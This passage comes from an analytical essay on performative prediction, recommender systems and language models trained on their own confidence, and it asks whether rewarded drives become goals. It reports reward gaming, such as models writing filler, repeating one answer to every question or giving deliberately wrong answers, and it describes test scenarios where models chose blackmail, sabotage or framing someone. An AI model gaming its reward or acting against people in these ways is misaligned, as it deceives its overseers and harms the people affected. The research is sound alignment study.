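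Vanessa Kosoy made a similar point with a small model. A machine predicts A or B at each step, choosing each as often as it believes it occurs. After the prediction "A", A happens 99 percent of the time. After the prediction "B", B always happens. The machine assumes that its predictions have no effect and only tries to learn how common B is. If it predicts B with frequency f, then B occurs with frequency

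f + 0.01 × (1 − f),

which is always a little more than f. A machine that predicts B half the time will observe it 50.5 percent of the time and raise its estimate, which makes B more common still. In the end, it predicts nothing but B. A world in which A almost always happened would have been nearly as predictable, but the machine drifts away from it because of the one percent of exceptions.

In a follow-up post, *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies Aren't Always About Self-Awareness*, John_Maxwell accepted that self-fulfilling forecasts can arise without self-awareness. For example, two machines that know nothing about themselves but see each other's forecasts could push each other towards a forecast that comes true. The post proposes asking for forecasts on the assumption that nobody will act on them. This would break the feedback loop, but such forecasts are hard to grade because the world they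 describe usually won't exist. To train the machine on real outcomes, people would have to actually ignore some of its forecasts.

### Choosing between forecasts that come true

Suppose a shop's software announces each morning how likely the bread is to run out by noon. If it announces 50 percent, some customers hurry and the bread runs out on half of those days. If it announces 99 percent, nearly everyone hurries and the bread runs out on 99 percent of those days. Both forecasts are perfectly accurate, so checking the record would reveal no fault in either.

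But they don't score the same. Log loss is average surprise, and training programs usually measure it in nats, each worth 1.44 bits. The expected losses are

50 percent: −0.5 × ln 0.5 − 0.5 × ln 0.5 = 0.69 nats

99 percent: −0.99 × ln 0.99 − 0.01 × ln 0.01 = 0.06 nats.

A system that chooses its forecast by expected score will announce a 99 percent chance of a bread shortage, and the announcement will empty the shelves. This forecast has the higher expected score because a more certain outcome is easier to predict, and the score does not account for the customers who go without bread.

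Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, studied this problem in general. A scoring rule is proper if a forecaster can expect no better score than the one it gets by reporting its true beliefs. The guarantee assumes that the report doesn't affect the outcome. In one of their examples, a newspaper's AI announces the probability p of a run on a bank, readers react, and the true probability becomes

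f(p) = p − 1.5 × (p − 0.1) × (p − 0.6) × (p − 0.9).

If the forecaster announces 10, 60 or 90 percent, the event occurs with exactly that probability. The table gives the expected log loss for each of these announcements, along with the best announcement for a forecaster optimizing only its score.

| Announced chance of a run | True chance after the announcement | Expected loss (nats) |
|---|---|---|
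| 10% | 10% | 0.33 |
| 60% | 60% | 0.67 |
| 90% | 90% | 0.33 |
| 97% | 94% | 0.25 |

The best-scoring forecast is slightly wrong and very probably ruins the bank, even though an honest forecast was available that would probably have saved it. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that under fairly mild conditions, the best-scoring forecast is almost never exactly accurate unless it lies at an extreme such as 0 or 100 percent.

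Better scoring rules help only in part. For yes-or-no questions, Oesterheld and colleagues show that a rule can keep the best-scoring forecast as close to the truth as one likes if there is a known limit on how strongly forecasts affect outcomes. But when several forecasts would come true, even this rule favours either the highest or the lowest of them. With three or more possible outcomes, no scoring rule can guarantee that the best-scoring forecast is this close to the truth. Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, also found that proper rules can reward manipulation, and constructed a simple class of rules that discourages it in a model of yes-or-no forecasts with audits.

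The other remedy is to change how the system picks its forecast. A system could take the outcomes of its last forecast as given, find the forecast that fits them best, announce it, and repeat. It would then never compare the outcomes that different forecasts would cause.

### Stable points

This kind of repeated retraining is a central topic in research on performative prediction, the study of predictions that influence what they predict. Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026), in *Dissecting Performative Prediction*, survey the field and set out two standards for a model. A model is performatively stable if no other model would do better on the data that its own use produces. It is performatively optimal if its loss on its own data is the lowest that any model achieves on the data that model would produce. In symbols, where L(θ, D) is the loss of model θ on data D, and D(θ)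 is the data that appears once θ is in use:

stable: θ minimizes L(·, D(θ))

optimal: θ minimizes L(θ, D(θ))

In general, stability and optimality do not imply each other. A developer can check that a model is stable using only the data it produced, but checking that it is optimal requires knowing how every other model would have affected the world. Ordinary retraining can therefore lead to a stable model even if the developer doesn't intend to influence anyone, while finding an optimal one takes a much wider search.

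In the bank example, retraining from a forecast of 50 percent gives 47.6 percent next and gradually settles at 10 percent. Retraining from 70 percent gives 71.8 percent next and eventually reaches 90 percent. A forecast of 60 percent is also accurate, but retraining moves away from it after the slightest error. Whether the bank survives depends on the starting forecast, not on the score.

Both of those endpoints are more predictable than 60 percent, but retraining makes the world more predictable only where people's reactions reinforce the forecast. Suppose a traffic service forecasts a jam with probability p, and drivers avoid the road in response, which changes the true probability to 0.75 − 0.5p. Retraining then moves a forecast of 90 percent to 30, then 60, then 45, and it eventually settles at 50, the most uncertain forecast possible. A system that chose its forecasts by their expected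 score could do no better.

### Do recommenders make people more predictable?

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist, made the best-known claim of this kind about systems already in use. In Human Compatible (2019), he argues that social media algorithms that maximize clicks learn to make users more predictable by changing their preferences. He says people with extreme political views are easier to predict, so the algorithms push users towards extremes.

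A recommender probably has an incentive to make its users more predictable, since it can supply what they will click if it knows what that is. Whether training exposes the recommender to this incentive depends on the system. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022) argues that recommenders trained for long-term results have a direct incentive to make users' preferences easier to satisfy, and supports this with simulated users. A recommender that learns only from the next click isn't rewarded in training for the later benefits of shifting preferences.

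But companies also select between versions of their software, which may work like the outer loop in population-based training. Netflix tests each change to its recommender on subscribers before adopting it. If a version made its users easier to please within a few weeks, it would do better in the test, even if it was trained to optimize only for the next click. Each version keeps its own users throughout the test, so it gets the benefit of changing them, which context swapping would remove. But people are hard to change, and a small gain from changing them could easily go unnoticed among larger gains from guessing what they already like.

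Evidence on how recommenders affect variety is mixed. *The Diversity Paradox revisited* (2026) simulated users who accepted recommendations at a fixed rate, and each person's consumption became less diverse over time with every recommender tested. *A survey on the impacts of recommender systems* (2024) describes a study in which one round of training made users slightly more alike, but the effect then faded. Repeated retraining made them steadily more alike with every recommender except one that chose at random.

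In field data from Netflix, by contrast, better recommendations made viewing slightly more varied. *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption* (Aridor, Chou and colleagues, 2026) compared two groups drawn from more than 8.5 million subscribers over 60 days in 2025. One group kept the recommender it started with, and the other received every improvement released in that time. Subscribers with the improved system played 1.2 percent more distinct titles and relied slightly more on recommendations. A standard index of how concentrated their viewing was on a few titles was 1.2 percent lower. Similarly, *The Value of Personalized Recommendations* (2025) found that Netflix's current system combines high engagement with high diversity.

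All the researchers in the 60-day experiment worked at Netflix, but its size and random assignment make it much better evidence about real viewers than any simulation. It counts against the idea that improving a recommender pushes everyone towards the same few hits. It is weak evidence for or against Russell's claim, because a viewer's habits can be both varied and predictable. Someone who watches a different documentary every night, always the one at the top of the screen, is very easy to predict. Both groups also had a recommender throughout, so the experiment can't show what years of using one does to a person.

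*Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) provides the clearest field evidence that a recommender's outputs change its own data. A short-video platform ran a campaign in which celebrities urged users to go to bed, and boosted these videos between 1 and 5 a.m. Users in the campaign group increased their late-night use by 14.75 percent and their overall use by 2.18 percent. The increase outlasted the campaign by several weeks because the recommender had learned from users' responses and kept showing them related videos.

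Luo and colleagues believe that the campaign revealed that some users already liked celebrity videos. The recommender had rarely shown them such videos, so it had little data on whether they liked them. On this reading, the lasting change came from better information about users' tastes, not from a change in those tastes. Users can also seem more predictable than they are. A recommender that shows people only what it already predicts they will like may predict their clicks very well but have little data on what else they would enjoy.

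The other reading is hard to rule out from behaviour alone. *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences* (2022) points out that when a system keeps learning from its users, an observer can't easily tell whether it has come to know them, they have changed on their own, or it has trained them. This is harder still for outsiders because, as *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023) notes, almost all the popular platforms keep their recommenders secret.

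*An Offer you Cannot Refuse?* (2023) comes closer to Russell's claim by examining whether Amazon's book recommender has made it harder over time for users to change their preferences. It uses public ratings to estimate this difficulty with a measure other researchers had proposed, called "Barrier-to-Exit". But the ratings don't include a comparable group of readers who never had the recommender, so a rise in the barrier could be due to the recommender or to readers becoming more settled in their tastes for other reasons.

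As of late 2026, Russell's mechanism works in simulations, but nobody has shown that it operates on a real platform. His further claim, that it has driven political extremism, has even less support. A platform could test the mechanism by randomly giving some users a recommender trained for long-term engagement and others a list sorted by date. After a year, it would briefly show both groups the same randomly chosen items. It would then train a new predictor for each group on some of that group's clicks and compare the predictors' errors on the rest. Using random items stops the recommender from making its users look predictable by choosing what they see. If the predictor for the recommender's users had the lower error, the recommender would have made the people themselves easier to predict.

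## Language models trained on their own confidence

A recommender can change its own data only through people, who are slow to change and hard to measure, but a language model can change its data directly. It writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token becomes part of the input from which it predicts the next. While it trains on other people's text, the model can't affect what it reads. Once it starts writing, its own output makes up more and more of its input, so rewarding it for confidence rewards it for making that input predictable to itself.

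Training a language model on its own confidence resembles SMiRL's reward for familiar boards, but the Tetris agent had a policy and a separate density model. A language model uses one network for both, so the probability it gives a token is also the probability that it will write that token. It can therefore avoid surprise just by varying its choices less. Repeating one token forever would eliminate surprise, but so would reciting a memorized poem or writing a proof the model was sure of.

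Predictable text also tends to make the text after it more predictable. In *From Simulation to Enaction*, G. and Lindsey (2026) had a 70-billion-parameter Llama model continue web text. With ordinary random sampling, its entropy per token stayed roughly constant. When they made the sampling less random, the entropy fell as the text went on, although the model was not rewarded for confidence.

### Three ways to score confidence

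Let p(t) be the model's probabilities for the token at position t, in an answer y that is n tokens long. The three most common rewards are

token entropy: r = −(1/n) · Σ H(p(t))

sequence probability: r = (1/n) · Σ log₂ p(y(t))

self-certainty: r = −(1/(n·V)) · Σ Σ log₂ ( V · p(j) )

V is the number of tokens in the vocabulary, and the inner sum in the last line runs over all of them. Self-certainty measures how far the probabilities are from uniform. For a four-token vocabulary, entropy and self-certainty compare as follows, in bits.

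| Probabilities of the four tokens | Entropy reward | Self-certainty |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | −2 | 0 |
| 0.5, 0.25, 0.125, 0.125 | −1.75 | 0.25 |
| 0.97, and 0.01 for each of the others | −0.24 | 2.99 |
| 0.9997, and 0.0001 for each of the others | −0.004 | 7.97 |

In most experiments, the self-certainty reward has caused less damage than the entropy reward. One might expect a model to exploit self-certainty more, because it keeps growing as the unlikely tokens become less likely, while the entropy reward can't rise above zero.

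A fourth reward, based on majority vote, depends only on the model's final answers, not on how it reaches them. The program samples several answers to a question and gives 1 to those that agree with the most common one and 0 to the rest. This encourages predictable conclusions.

### Early gains

In *Learning to Reason without External Rewards*, Zhao, Kang and colleagues (2025) trained models on 7,500 maths problems with self-certainty as the only reward, a method they call Intuitor. They used GRPO, a standard algorithm that samples several answers to the same question and makes those that score above the group's average more likely. For comparison, they also ran GRPO with a reward for correct answers. The table gives scores in percent for Qwen2.5-3B, a model with 3 billion parameters.

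| Test | Before training | Self-certainty | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school maths) | 67.3 | 79.2 | 82.6 |
| MATH500 (competition maths) | 54.4 | 61.2 | 63.6 |
| LiveCodeBench (writing programs) | 9.3 | 15.3 | 8.5 |
| CRUXEval-O (predicting a program's output) | 23.6 | 41.6 | 34.1 |

The self-certainty model made its gains in maths within the first ten steps of training. It scored 81.1 on GSM8K and 61.8 on MATH500 after those steps, both slightly higher than at the end of the run. The model trained on correct answers was still improving at that point.

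In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Entropy Minimization in LLM Reasoning*, Agarwal, Zhang and colleagues (2025) rewarded low entropy, summed over the answer rather than averaged. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model's average score on five maths tests rose from 24.9 to 42.9 percent, close to the 42.1 and 43.9 percent reached by two methods that used correct answers. The researchers stopped each run early using a validation set, so these figures don't show the effect of longer training.

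The gains also depended on what the model could already do. On MATH500, the same reward raised Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's score only from 40.6 to 41.0 percent, while a reward for correct answers raised it to 52.0 percent. On a test of predicting an individual's values from statements about them, confidence training left a Qwen model's accuracy at about 66 percent. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that the method helps only where a model's more confident answers are more likely to be correct.

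### What happened when training went on

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Lunch*, tried all three confidence rewards on several Qwen models. Scores generally rose for about 20 steps and then fell, in some cases below where they started. One model, already trained heavily on maths, kept improving. Zhang and colleagues also sorted Qwen2.5-3B's answers to 496 of the MATH500 problems by whether they were right and whether they followed the required format.

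| Steps | Right, in the right format | Right, in the wrong format | All right answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 260 | 31 | 291 |
| 20 | 288 | 1 | 289 |
| 40 | 261 | 0 | 261 |

(The paper gives the last total as 235, which is the number of wrong answers.) After 20 steps, the model solved no more problems than before, but it had learned to put its answers where the marking program checked for them. By step 40 it was solving fewer problems.

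Zhang and colleagues blame the decline on overconfidence. Words such as "but" and "wait", which often signal a change of direction, tend to appear where the model is uncertain, so a reward for low entropy discourages them. In Qwen3-1.7B, the frequency of these words fell from 0.054 to 0.034 over 80 steps, but half of that drop came in the first 20 steps, when scores were rising. Zhang and colleagues reply that the model began with too many such words and ended with too few. That is possible, but the word counts alone can't show what the right number is.

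He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, ran the largest comparison, with five rewards on a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model and about 17,000 problems. How a model failed depended on how its reward was calculated. Multiplying the probabilities of all the tokens favours short answers, since each extra token can only lower the product, and this reward led to answers too brief to be useful. Rewarding low average entropy per token favours padding, and models with this type of reward repeated themselves. For example, if a 100-token answer averages 1 bit per token, adding 100 tokens of perfectly predictable repetition improves its reward from −1 to −0.5.

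In the most extreme case, Zhao and colleagues rewarded a 1.5-billion-parameter model for low entropy. The model was already prone to repetition, and after a few updates it wrote the same character over and over, whatever the question. Like an agent that stays in a dark room because nothing there surprises it, the model had made text that was easy for it to predict.

Self-certainty and majority voting failed more slowly, but even with the most stable settings He and colleagues could find, collapse came at around 1,000 steps. Several of their self-certainty runs neither collapsed nor improved much, a partial exception to the rise and fall they describe as universal. Results with self-certainty also differ between laboratories. Zhao and colleagues' Qwen2.5-3B held its peak for two passes through the same maths problems on which Zhang and colleagues saw the model decline. Small differences in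 settings may be responsible, because Zhao and colleagues found that cutting the learning rate to a third prevented a decline in a larger model.

Majority voting shows how closely a model's behaviour follows its reward. Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen maths model this way. On the hardest set of problems, its scores peaked after 400 to 600 steps. It then began to write nearly random tokens followed by the same final answer to almost every question. Only the final answer counted towards the reward. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) describes a model that correctly calculated that a solution needed 68.4 grams of sucrose, then gave 0 as its final answer. It also answered 0 to an unrelated question about a wheel.

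### Sharpening or gaming

These results have two explanations. Training may sharpen the model, so that it more often gives an answer it already favoured, or the model may game the reward by producing outputs that score well but are not answers.

He and colleagues work out the sharpening account for majority voting. They assume the usual penalty for moving away from the previous model, with strength β. If the training program fully optimized against one round of votes, the odds of the majority answer would be multiplied by e^(1/β):

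new odds = old odds × e^(1/β)

With β equal to 1, successive updates would raise the frequency of an answer that the model gives 60 percent of the time to 80 percent, then 92, then 97. Real updates are smaller but go in the same direction. The formula doesn't depend on whether the answer is right, so a wrong answer that the model favours becomes more frequent just as fast.

Their test on single problems fits this well. They trained the model separately on each of 25 problems, using sequence probability as the reward. On 22 of them, the model only became more confident in its initial answer, whether that answer was right or wrong. On the other three, its answer changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right.

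Training on one problem can still help the model with another. He and colleagues chose 32 problems on which the model's majority answer was almost always wrong and trained it on those. It grew more certain of its wrong answers, yet its scores on two other maths tests improved. The training can't have taught it correct solutions, so it must have learned something more general, perhaps a habit of finishing an argument and stating the result. *One-shot Entropy Minimization for Language Model Reasoning* also reports substantial gains, from about ten updates on a single problem with no answer provided.

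One result doesn't fit simple sharpening, which would leave a model no more accurate than a majority vote of its original answers. He et al. used majority voting to train a 7-billion-parameter model on the 30 problems of a mathematics competition, without the answers. Its average accuracy on those problems reached 68.1 percent, compared with 50.8 percent for a majority vote of 1,024 answers from the original model, a difference of about five problems. Some majority answers must have changed from wrong to right during training, probably because practice on some problems helped with others.

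Sharpening can't explain the collapse either. If the majority answer is right for 40 percent of questions, a model that only sharpens should level off at 40 percent accuracy. Instead, accuracy can fall almost to zero, because the model replaces its original majority answers with a single answer to every question. The proof by He and colleagues assumes that the majority answer to each question never changes, but in the collapse it does. Gaming is the better explanation because, as Shafayat and colleagues note, giving the same response to every question earns the highest possible reward.

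The evidence suggests that the early gains come from sharpening and better formatting, and the late collapse from gaming. The amount of training material seems to affect whether models collapse. He and colleagues found that models trained on 32 or 128 problems stayed stable for 600 steps, while those trained on 512 or more collapsed. They suggest that a model trained on a small set can fit each problem separately, without changing how it behaves on other problems.

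A related experiment comes closer to steering. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) describes models that learned to state how confident they were in each answer. A badly designed reward lowered their accuracy, mainly on harder questions. This can happen if, for example, a right answer earns 1 point and the reward subtracts twice the squared gap between the stated confidence and the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong). A model that has a 20 percent chance of being right and says so can expect 0.2 − 2 × 0.16 = −0.12 points. If it gives an answer it knows to be wrong and states a confidence of zero, it gets 0. Whenever its chance of success is below 50 percent, the model can expect a higher score from a deliberately wrong answer than from trying.

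*What Broke & Why* (2026) explains that ordinary reinforcement learning also lowers entropy, because strengthening successful answers takes probability away from all the others. A fall in entropy therefore does not by itself show that a model has come to favour predictability.

### Rewarding unlikely answers

Other researchers worry that models settle on one line of reasoning too early, and give them a bonus for curiosity. *CDE* (2025) adds a bonus for answers with high perplexity, a standard measure of how improbable a model finds a text (2 raised to the average surprise in bits). The bonus can't exceed a fixed fraction of the task reward. If right answers earn 1, wrong ones earn −1 and the limit is a quarter, then:

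| Answer | Reward if the model found it likely | Highest reward if it found it unlikely |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 1 | 1.25 |
| Wrong | −1 | −0.75 |

Right answers always receive more reward than wrong ones, with the largest bonus for unlikely right answers and the largest penalty for confident wrong ones. *Count Counts* (2025) instead rewards rarely visited states of the reasoning. It discards isolated spikes in the bonus and ignores program code that is irrelevant to a maths problem, much as Pathak and colleagues tried to make their agent ignore leaves moving in the breeze.

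These precautions matter because a language model can make its own noisy television by writing random tokens at any time. *Rethinking Entropy Regularization in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) shows that when the reward for entropy is too strong, a model's coherent solutions turn into largely meaningless strings, with high entropy at nearly every token. Taken to extremes, rewarding either confidence or uncertainty stops a model from solving maths problems, because it ends up in the dark room in the first case and the dice room in the second.

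Rewards for consistency and curiosity can also work together. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) rewards consistent reasoning but adds a curiosity term that favors less probable steps, because the consistency score depends on comparing different answers.

A reward for entropy can help at first, even without a task reward. In *Entropy Maximization Alone Can Improve LLM Reasoning Performance*, Wang found that it improved a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen maths model's MATH500 performance by 27.4 percent. If rewards for confidence and for entropy can both produce early gains, those gains are poor evidence that the model lacked confidence. But not every disturbance helps. When Zhao and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-3B random rewards, its performance got much worse.

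### Judges that favour probable text

Developers often use one language model to grade another's answers. *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2024) found that such judges tend to give higher scores to text with lower perplexity, whether they or another model wrote it. This might look like a preference for predictable text that arose without being specifically rewarded.

The effect is moderate. *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) asked judges to compare answers in different languages and found a correlation of about −0.3 to −0.4 between their preferences and the difference in perplexity. That accounts for 9 to 16 percent of the variation in their preferences. The judges still favoured English when both answers were equally probable.

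Even a strong bias of this kind would not be a preference about the world. The judge's score doesn't change what it reads next, and the judge sacrifices nothing to get probable text. It may treat probability as a sign of quality, as a teacher might give higher marks to neat handwriting without caring how anyone writes outside school. If developers train another model on the judge's scores, that model may learn to write text to which the judge assigns high probability. The world then becomes more predictable to the judge, but only because the developers used its scores for training.

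### Would such a model choose easier tasks?

In most of this training, a model can't learn to look for easier questions, because the program picks the questions. GRPO also cancels the benefit of getting an easy question. Suppose two answers to an easy question have self-certainty scores of 20 and 22, and two answers to a hard question have scores of 10 and 12. GRPO subtracts each group's average and divides by the group's spread, which gives −1 and +1 in both cases. In Krueger and colleagues' terms, an incentive to seek easier questions may exist, but this training hides it.

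The model can still add easy text to its own answers. In one experiment, Zhao and colleagues scored answers with a frozen copy of the original model. After about 100 updates, the trained model had learned to append a second, already solved problem to its answer. This raised its self-certainty score while its accuracy collapsed. Scoring with the current model instead prevented this in their runs. They also mention that a model trained on confusing or incomplete questions may become more confident when writing its own problem-like text than when answering the question it was asked.

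In both cases, the easier text was part of an answer to a question the program had set, and in the first case adding it directly raised the reward. This only slightly resembles a student changing the subject to something they know. None of these studies (Zhao et al., Agarwal et al., Zhang et al., He et al. and Shafayat et al.) reports a test in which a confidence-trained model could choose between a more regular task and a less regular one. Some systems let a model write training problems, but with a different reward. He et al. describe one, R-Zero, that rewards the problem-writing model most when the solver is about 50 percent confident.

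A direct test would train two copies of one model, one on self-certainty and the other on correct answers, and then let each choose between two sets of problems. The sets should differ in regularity but be equally hard, since both copies may favour problems they can solve. If the copy trained on self-certainty chose the regular set more often than the other copy did, even when the irregular set was worth more points, that would be evidence that the training had affected what the model seeks as well as how it writes.

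## Whether a rewarded drive becomes a terminal goal

Suppose a model trained on self-certainty did choose the regular problems, even at a cost in points. It might still want regularity only because regular problems had always gone with something else. A reward for predictability produces a terminal goal only if five things are true:

1. The objective keeps rewarding predictable conditions for as long as training lasts.
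2. The trained policy represents those conditions as a goal and does not merely follow habits that lead to them.
3. The goal survives when the reward stops.
4. It carries over to settings unlike those in training.
5. The agent pursues it for its own sake and not as a means to something else.

### Rewards that last

Several of the objectives don't satisfy the first premise. A reward for prediction error is highest in the dice room, and a reward for learning progress disappears once the agent has learned a place. SMiRL's reward for familiar states lasts. So does a reward for empowerment, but it rewards predictable effects of the agent's own actions and not other kinds of order. Rewards for a language model's confidence also last, but they apply to the text it writes. Learners that change the data they receive have a lasting incentive only where training or selection exposes them to it.

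Even if goals can outlive the rewards that produced them, a temporary reward for learning would leave a lasting goal only if training happened to stop at the right moment. An agent might come to like the workshop while it was still learning the buttons. But the reward for learning fades while training is still going on, and further training would then weaken the liking.

### A goal, a habit or a number

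Alignment researchers have long argued over whether reward gives an agent a goal at all. In *Reward is not the optimization target*, Alex Turner calls an agent a reward optimizer if it reliably prefers reward without the task to the task without reward. A person eating pizza would fit this definition if they preferred the brain's reward signal without the pizza to the pizza without the signal. Turner argues that deep reinforcement learning will not generally produce such agents.

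His main example is a robot whose trainer presses a button each time it puts rubbish in a bin. Each press strengthens whatever the network was computing at the time, such as recognizing rubbish and reaching for it. Even if the robot later works out that the button changes its network, it has no reason to press it, because none of the computations that training strengthened were about the button. It even has a reason not to, since pressing the button would train it to press buttons instead of picking up rubbish.

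Turner argues that selecting agents for high reward need not produce agents that want reward, because training selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies reward. If the goal is the only red object in training, selecting for reward also selects for going to red objects. Some theorems guarantee that an agent will end up with the best possible policy for its reward, but they require far more exploration than any real agent could do, since an agent that tried every action at least once would soon destroy itself.

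Paul Christiano, who works on AI alignment, objected in the comments. He argued that if an agent understands the world well, it will tend to get more reward by choosing whatever it expects to be rewarded than by completing the task, so he expects gradient descent to favour the first policy over time. Lukas Finnveden added that even small gaps between the reward and the task are enough for this, because an AI trained on human ratings can almost always do slightly better by working out what the rater will like.

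Steven Byrnes took a position in between. Reward and task completion usually coincide in the first examples an agent meets, so it may come to want either or both. If it wants to complete the task and already understands its own situation, it may avoid experiences that would make it want reward instead. Byrnes therefore concluded only that an agent won't necessarily try to maximize reward.

The kind of algorithm may matter too. Turner later restricted his essay's argument to policy-gradient methods, which adjust a policy directly without planning through a model. The post *when is reward ever the optimization target* cites an argument by the writer gwern that reward is the target for a broad range of algorithms. Even Turner's narrower argument may not hold, because a policy-gradient method can train a network that has learned to plan internally. Turner also expected agents to form other values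 before they could form any about reward, but a language model has already been trained on text about reward when its reinforcement learning begins. He noted in the essay that he had not analysed that case.

Neither side of this dispute predicts that the agent will value predictability. The Tetris agent might have learned to want low piles, as Turner's argument suggests, or the reward number itself, as Christiano's suggests. Only a third possibility, that it wants familiar boards, satisfies the second premise. All three goals lead to the same play in ordinary Tetris, but two changes would make them lead to different behavior. One is to add many boards with tall towers to the agent's history, which makes towers familiar. The other is to offer the agent a switch that makes its density model assign every board a probability of 1. Flipping the switch would keep the reward at its maximum, log₂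 1 = 0, however chaotic the board.

| What the agent wants | With a history of towers | With the switch on offer |
|---|---|---|
| Low piles | Keeps clearing rows | Ignores it |
| Familiar boards | Builds towers | Ignores it |
| High reward | Builds towers | Uses it |

The first change has to come after training, with learning switched off, because otherwise the agent could learn to build towers as a new habit. SMiRL's policy could pass this test, since its inputs include the density model's parameters.

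Researchers can also read the reasoning that a language model writes before it acts, but this is becoming less informative. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Lindsey's team therefore wants better ways to inspect a model's internal activity directly. Such a method could help with the second premise if researchers used it to find that the network computed how predictable a place was and that changing the result changed where the agent went.

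### What is left when the reward stops

If a policy's weights are frozen after training, removing an exploration bonus or other intrinsic reward will not change how it behaves in the same situations. This persistence is not evidence about the agent's values, because frozen weights preserve every behaviour, including useless ones.

If learning continues, the agent still has its old value function, which predicts rewards that no longer come. A standard rule for updating the value V of the current room, for an agent that stays there, is

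new V = V + α · (r + γ · V − V)

where α is the learning rate, r the reward and γ the discount factor. An agent rewarded for empowerment values the workshop at 200 bits when γ is 0.99. If the reward drops to 0 and α is 0.1, each step multiplies V by 0.999, so the value takes 693 steps to halve. Now suppose another room offers 0.5 a step, which is worth 50 in total, and the agent knows this. It will stay in the workshop for almost 1,400 steps before V falls below 50, and will give up about 690 units of reward by doing so. Someone watching might easily conclude that it loves the workshop, when it is only slow to correct an outdated estimate.

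An exploration bonus usually leaves less of this behind. The bonus shrinks during training, so the value estimates have already fallen by the time anyone removes it. The agent mostly keeps what it found while exploring. If the bonus led it to a key that unlocks a task reward, the task reward will keep it going back for the key. Skills that no reward supports can decay, as they did in Pathak and colleagues' Mario agent when its curiosity reward ran out.

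Rong and Kleiman-Weiner (2024), in *Value Internalization*, tested this kind of loss. Their learner moved around a 5-by-5 grid with three obstacles and a green square, all placed at random. It could turn or step forward, and each step forward reduced its reward by 0.045. A simulated caregiver gave it a reward of 0.4 each time it reached the green square, and the program then generated a new grid. Each episode lasted 20 steps.

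After 6,000 episodes the caregiver left, and training went on without the 0.4. Performance quickly fell to zero. The result was much the same in ten separate runs.

The penalty for walking probably explains much of why the behaviour disappeared so quickly. While the caregiver was there, a trip of four steps forward earned 0.4 − 0.18 = 0.22. Afterwards the same trip earned −0.18, and the learner did best by turning on the spot. The experiment shows that training removes a behaviour once it brings a net penalty, but it didn't test a preference that carries no penalty, which could last much longer.

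A second learner had an extra network, the internalized social reward model. While the caregiver was present, this network learned to predict the caregiver's reward from the current state and action. After the caregiver left, the network's predictions replaced that reward. The second learner kept reaching green squares as often as a learner whose caregiver had stayed.

Learners could also use the internal model to keep learning in new settings. Rong and Kleiman-Weiner trained learners for 6,000 episodes on grids with one obstacle, then moved them to grids with five. Some had frozen weights, some kept learning from the internal model, and some from the caregiver's real reward. Those using the internal model did significantly better than the frozen ones and did not differ significantly from those using the real reward. The internal model can transfer more easily than the policy because it only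 has to identify a good outcome, while the policy has to find a way to reach it.

In another version, the caregiver rewarded the learner when a second character reached the green square. A boulder blocked that character's path, and only the learner could move it. After 2,400 episodes the caregiver left. The plain learner stopped helping, but the one with the internal model kept moving boulders in grids it hadn't seen.

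Internalization can also go wrong. When the internal model had only a twelfth of the usual training data, the rewards it gave rose after the caregiver left, but the learner reached fewer green squares. The learner had found a loop of moves to which the model wrongly gave high rewards.

This is the clearest evidence here that a rewarded behaviour can outlast its original reward, but the agent never went without reward, because the source had moved inside the agent. SMiRL's reward is already internal in one respect, since the program computes it from the agent's own density model and no caregiver can withdraw it. Such a reward can continue indefinitely, but while it does, we can't tell whether the goal would survive without it.

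Copying a reward for predictability would also be harder than copying a reward for reaching a green square. SMiRL's reward depends on the history of the episode, so a network given only the current state and action can't predict it. Rong and Kleiman-Weiner leave open what kind of internal model could reward curiosity and exploration, which also depend on history.

### Keys, chests and language models

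Goal misgeneralization happens when an agent in a new situation competently pursues a goal that merely coincided with the rewarded one during training. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) describes one of the best-known experiments, in which Langosco and colleagues (2022) trained an agent to open chests with keys. In new environments with plenty of keys, the agent collected keys and ignored the chests. Thorstad also describes an agent that learned to harvest trees where there were many of them. It chopped as fast as it could, which caused deforestation in other environments.

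The key experiment gives reason to doubt that a preference for predictability must stay a means. Keys in that game were useful only for opening chests, yet the agent kept collecting keys that were of no use to it. Similarly, an agent that benefited from orderly surroundings throughout training might later seek them where they don't help, even if order itself was never rewarded. The experiment also shows how hard it is to predict which correlate of the reward an agent will learn to pursue.

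Thorstad doubts that such results are strong evidence about advanced systems. He argues that broader training leaves fewer ways for a goal to misgeneralize, and that any current language model can explain why hoarding keys would be a mistake. The first point is reasonable, but the second is weak evidence, because a model can explain what is wrong with an action and then take it. In a typical example from Anthropic's tests of its Claude 4 models, a model noted in its reasoning that using someone's affair as leverage could count as blackmail, and then recommended doing it.

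In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) looked for training that would stop this behaviour and carry over to other situations. Their main test put a model into fictional scenarios where it could reach its goal by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22 percent of cases.

They first trained it on about 10,000 examples in which a model resisted very similar temptations. This lowered the rate only to 15 percent. They then included the ethical reasons for refusing in the example answers, which lowered the rate to about 3 percent, and to about 1 percent with nearly three times as much data.

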